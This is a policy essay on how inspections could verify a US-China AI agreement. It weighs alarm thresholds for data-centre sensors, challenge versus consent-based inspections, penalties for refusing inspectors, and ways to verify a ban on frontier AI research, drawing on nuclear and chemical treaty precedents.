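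Negotiators would still be making a political decision when they set the alarm threshold, because it would determine how many inspections took place and how much cheating the parties were prepared to miss. In the simulation of a power detector by Kimpson and colleagues, false alarms occurred on about 0.15 per cent of days without a large training run. At 100 data centres this would mean about 55 false alarms a year. If each one triggered an inspection, they would use up an annual limit of 20 before the summer. A stricter threshold that removed almost two-thirds of them would bring them within the limit, but it would leave no inspections for real violations and would miss more disguised training.

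The nuclear test-ban treaty's sensors could in principle have triggered inspections automatically, but governments still required a vote to approve each one. Negotiators of an AI agreement may be no more willing to give up that control, especially since an unusual pattern of chip use is harder to interpret than a seismic signal.

Someone also has to interpret any alarm. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares AI monitoring with the radars that warn of a nuclear attack. Each side knows that the other can see a missile launch, which helps deterrence work. But a dangerous advance in AI might be apparent only to a panel of experts who often disagree. A contributor to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that, even in the plan's own scenario, the people in charge can explain away evidence that appears.

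Clear measurements do not determine the response either. The IAEA's laboratories had shown that North Korea's declaration was false, yet the Security Council imposed no penalty when the country refused a special inspection. An automatic trigger would have saved some weeks at the beginning but would not have changed what the Council was willing to do.

The draft by Scher and colleagues has a more promising automatic rule for declared data centres. If the secretariat cannot get sufficient assurance that chips are not doing forbidden work, the host must switch them off, and inspectors must verify that they stay off. Nobody has to prove a breach, and a host that lets its sensors fail loses the use of its chips. But the secretariat must judge what counts as sufficient assurance, and any Council member can veto its decisions, so China or the United States could block the closure of a data centre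 in its own country.

A trigger therefore mainly shifts the political decision to the point when governments set the threshold. That is still worthwhile, because they would choose it before they knew whose data centre would set off the first alarm. After an alarm, an inspection would go ahead unless a government acted to stop it, whereas today a government that wants an inspection has to push for one. That advantage would disappear if the parties could raise the threshold whenever an alarm embarrassed one of them. Undeclared data centres would remain the harder problem, since the only sensors they could trigger are those on the power grid or in the chip supply chain.

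### Who can stop an inspection

If inspections went ahead unless a large majority objected, an accused state's allies could not block them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has this rule, which favours the requesting state as much as negotiators could manage short of abolishing the vote, but no challenge inspection has taken place under it in 29 years. The rule removes an obstacle that arises only after a request, and the main reason inspections have not happened is that governments are reluctant to request them.

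In a council of two, the rule would let the requesting state inspect whenever it liked. Even if the host could vote, its one vote would be only half of the total, too few to stop a visit. Requiring both countries to approve would give the host a veto. The US and China would therefore have to choose between inspection on demand and a veto, or add other members whom both trusted. Scher and colleagues chose the veto because they want the agreement to reflect the power of the two countries, since it would not exist without them. They expect each country's own intelligence work to provide additional assurance.

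States could also abuse inspection on demand. A leading AI laboratory is a more attractive target for commercial espionage than most chemical plants, and a rival could time its request for the weeks before an important release. Under the chemical convention, the Executive Council can consider charging the cost of an abusive request to the state that made it, but that would be a small price for a look at a competitor's work. A yearly limit on requests would be a better safeguard, because a state that wasted them on harassment would have fewer left when it had a real suspicion.

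### Making refusal a breach

If a party has a duty to admit inspectors and refuses, the other parties don't have to prove what the inspectors would have found. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a lack of cooperation as a procedural violation, or that parties could treat it more severely, since it "could be presumed to indicate a substantive violation".

The procedural version is easier to defend because it punishes the host for breaking its promise to admit inspectors, which everyone can see, rather than for a forbidden training run that nobody has found. The presumption that a host who obstructs inspectors is hiding a violation would sometimes be wrong. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors partly to protect himself, and Iran now has reason to fear that its enemies would use inspection reports to choose targets.

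Some refusals might not be the government's choice. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that American laboratories and data centres are privately owned, that Congress controls legislation and that courts rule on property and constitutional claims. A judge could delay a visit that the president had promised to allow. China might see this as deliberate obstruction, particularly if the delay gave the company time to delete files. The United States would need to pass the necessary laws before the agreement took effect.

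The penalty also has to be large enough. A host that is cheating will admit inspectors only if

cost of refusing ≥ chance that inspectors find the violation × punishment for the violation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the punishment for a violation is 100 and inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of finding it. The penalty for refusing inspection must then be at least 80 to deter a cheat from refusing. If the penalty is only 40, the cheat will refuse, and so will an innocent host that values its secrets at 50, so a refusal reveals little. If managed access reduces the innocent host's loss to 20, that host will accept the inspection. The cheat will still refuse, even if managed access also reduces the chance of finding the violation to 50 per cent. Protecting secrets can therefore make a refusal more informative.

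The penalty North Korea faced in 1993 was too small to make it open its sites, and it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead. Scher and colleagues try to deter such withdrawals by requiring a year's notice, during which the departing state would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters. That would be a heavy loss for a state that obeyed the rule, but a state that had decided to break the agreement would obey only under threat.

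The threats in these proposals tend to be either weak or enormous. Under the draft, the Council could order more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions, but either of its first two members could presumably block a decision against itself. A party could then act alone, using measures ranging from trade restrictions to cyberattacks and airstrikes. Under Plan A, the final threat is to destroy computing power on both sides. A president might believe that a rival would carry out that threat over a secret superintelligence project, but not over a three-day delay at one warehouse. A smaller penalty that needed no vote, such as an automatic halt to chip deliveries until inspectors got in, would be more credible.

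### When the forbidden activity is research

A limit on training runs becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. They would therefore also ban some research, including work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. This ban is harder to verify because a forbidden experiment may not need a data centre.

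*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* reports that developers created about half of the new methods used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft agreement would let anyone keep the equivalent of 16 H100s without declaring them. No known method could find all such clusters, and a challenge inspection cannot begin until inspectors have a location to inspect.

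The study lists 28 ways to verify a research ban. For covert projects, it relies most on whistleblowers and intelligence. Thousands or tens of thousands of people probably have the necessary skills, and criminal penalties would discourage many of them. The study's speculative estimate is that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. It suggests asylum for informants' families and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid financial whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010.

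Inspectors with a lead could seek a search warrant from an international judge appointed with the host country's consent, then search at short notice to prevent a tip-off. They would look for files and notes, because researchers usually record their ideas and experiments. The nuclear bomb documents that inspectors seized in Baghdad in 1991 show how valuable such records can be. But those were on paper, and a small AI team could encrypt or erase its files in minutes.

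Interviews might reveal more, as a Soviet scientist's remark about smallpox did in 1991. The draft agreement would let American and Chinese interviewers question researchers. But a researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, and few people would admit to a secret state project with one of their government's officials present.

At declared companies, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* favours automated review. An AI program could check code for forbidden methods and report only whether it found any, to protect the rest of the company's work. Inspectors could also examine the code of training runs on large, monitored clusters. A covert team may discover a method on a few chips, but many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale. If inspectors recognised new methods on the monitored clusters, the team would have to run its large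 tests on hidden chips, which would be easier to detect.

The inspectors would need to know what they were looking for. Leklem and Maheshwari write that the question changes from whether a substance is present to "is this capability dangerous?" Two honest experts could disagree about whether a page of code improves a medical program or AI in general. The agreement would need a body to settle such questions quickly, and its rulings would be as political as the choice of threshold for an alarm.

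Automation could make covert projects much harder to detect. At present such a project needs skilled people, any of whom might report it. If AI systems can do the research, the project needs only chips and a capable model, and far fewer people could report it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* therefore treats secret data centres as the hardest problem.

### The case for relying mainly on consent

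Governments might accept consent-based inspections much sooner than challenge inspections, and wide membership matters for AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A weaker inspection rule that every country with many chips signed could provide more information than a strong one that only two or three governments signed.

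Consent also lets the host protect its secrets in ways that suit each site. The draft agreement already allows less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive facilities, such as those of intelligence agencies. Without this flexibility, a government might keep its most important data centres out of the agreement.

The strongest argument for consent is that continuous monitoring would probably find more than rare visits would. The IAEA could account for almost all of Iran's declared highly enriched uranium even after Iran withdrew other access. A sensor that records all year can cover a 29-day training run, which a few visits would probably miss. A host is more likely to maintain the sensor well if it wants the arrangement to work.

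Permanent monitoring could also be hard to staff. Leklem and Maheshwari note that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that trained good people could quickly lose them to the companies they inspected. AI methods also change within months, so the inspectors would have to keep learning.

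Choussat and Khoja argue that the loss of secrets would be smaller than it seems, because employees of AI companies change jobs and publish research, and foreign intelligence services can bribe insiders or break into networks. The argument has some force, but an inspector with access to every message and line of code gets nearly everything, which is more than a spy is likely to steal. METR's experience suggests that even this much access might not be enough to measure the pace of research accurately.

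### The case for a right to challenge

A host can withdraw its consent when access begins to matter, as Iran did when it removed surveillance equipment in 2022. Permanent inspectors at a declared AI company would also miss a second laboratory that the government ran elsewhere, as the IAEA missed Iraq's undeclared nuclear work before 1991.

Choussat and Khoja would cover this gap by comparing chip production with declared data centres and checking satellite images and electricity use. These methods might reveal a large hidden project but work less well for smaller ones. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, acknowledges that the plan's authors had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. When chip records point to a building and the host denies hiding anything, inspectors have to go in. If all inspections require consent, the host can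 lawfully refuse, and the other side must accept the doubt or act on it.

A challenge right would give both governments another option before sanctions or sabotage. It would also let an innocent host disprove a false report by opening the building. These benefits are lost if each country can veto inspections of its own territory, or if nobody dares to request one. A rule that the host has no vote would prevent the veto, and an allowance of visits that need no accusation would address the reluctance to ask.

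Consent-based and challenge inspections can support each other at declared data centres. Sensors the host has agreed to could run all year, and an unexplained gap or mismatch could lead to a compulsory visit. To inspect a suspected hidden site, a government would still have to use one of its compulsory visits, based on outside evidence. Combining the two models would expose military and commercial secrets to a rival, and no agreement between Washington and Moscow let either side choose inspection sites so freely.
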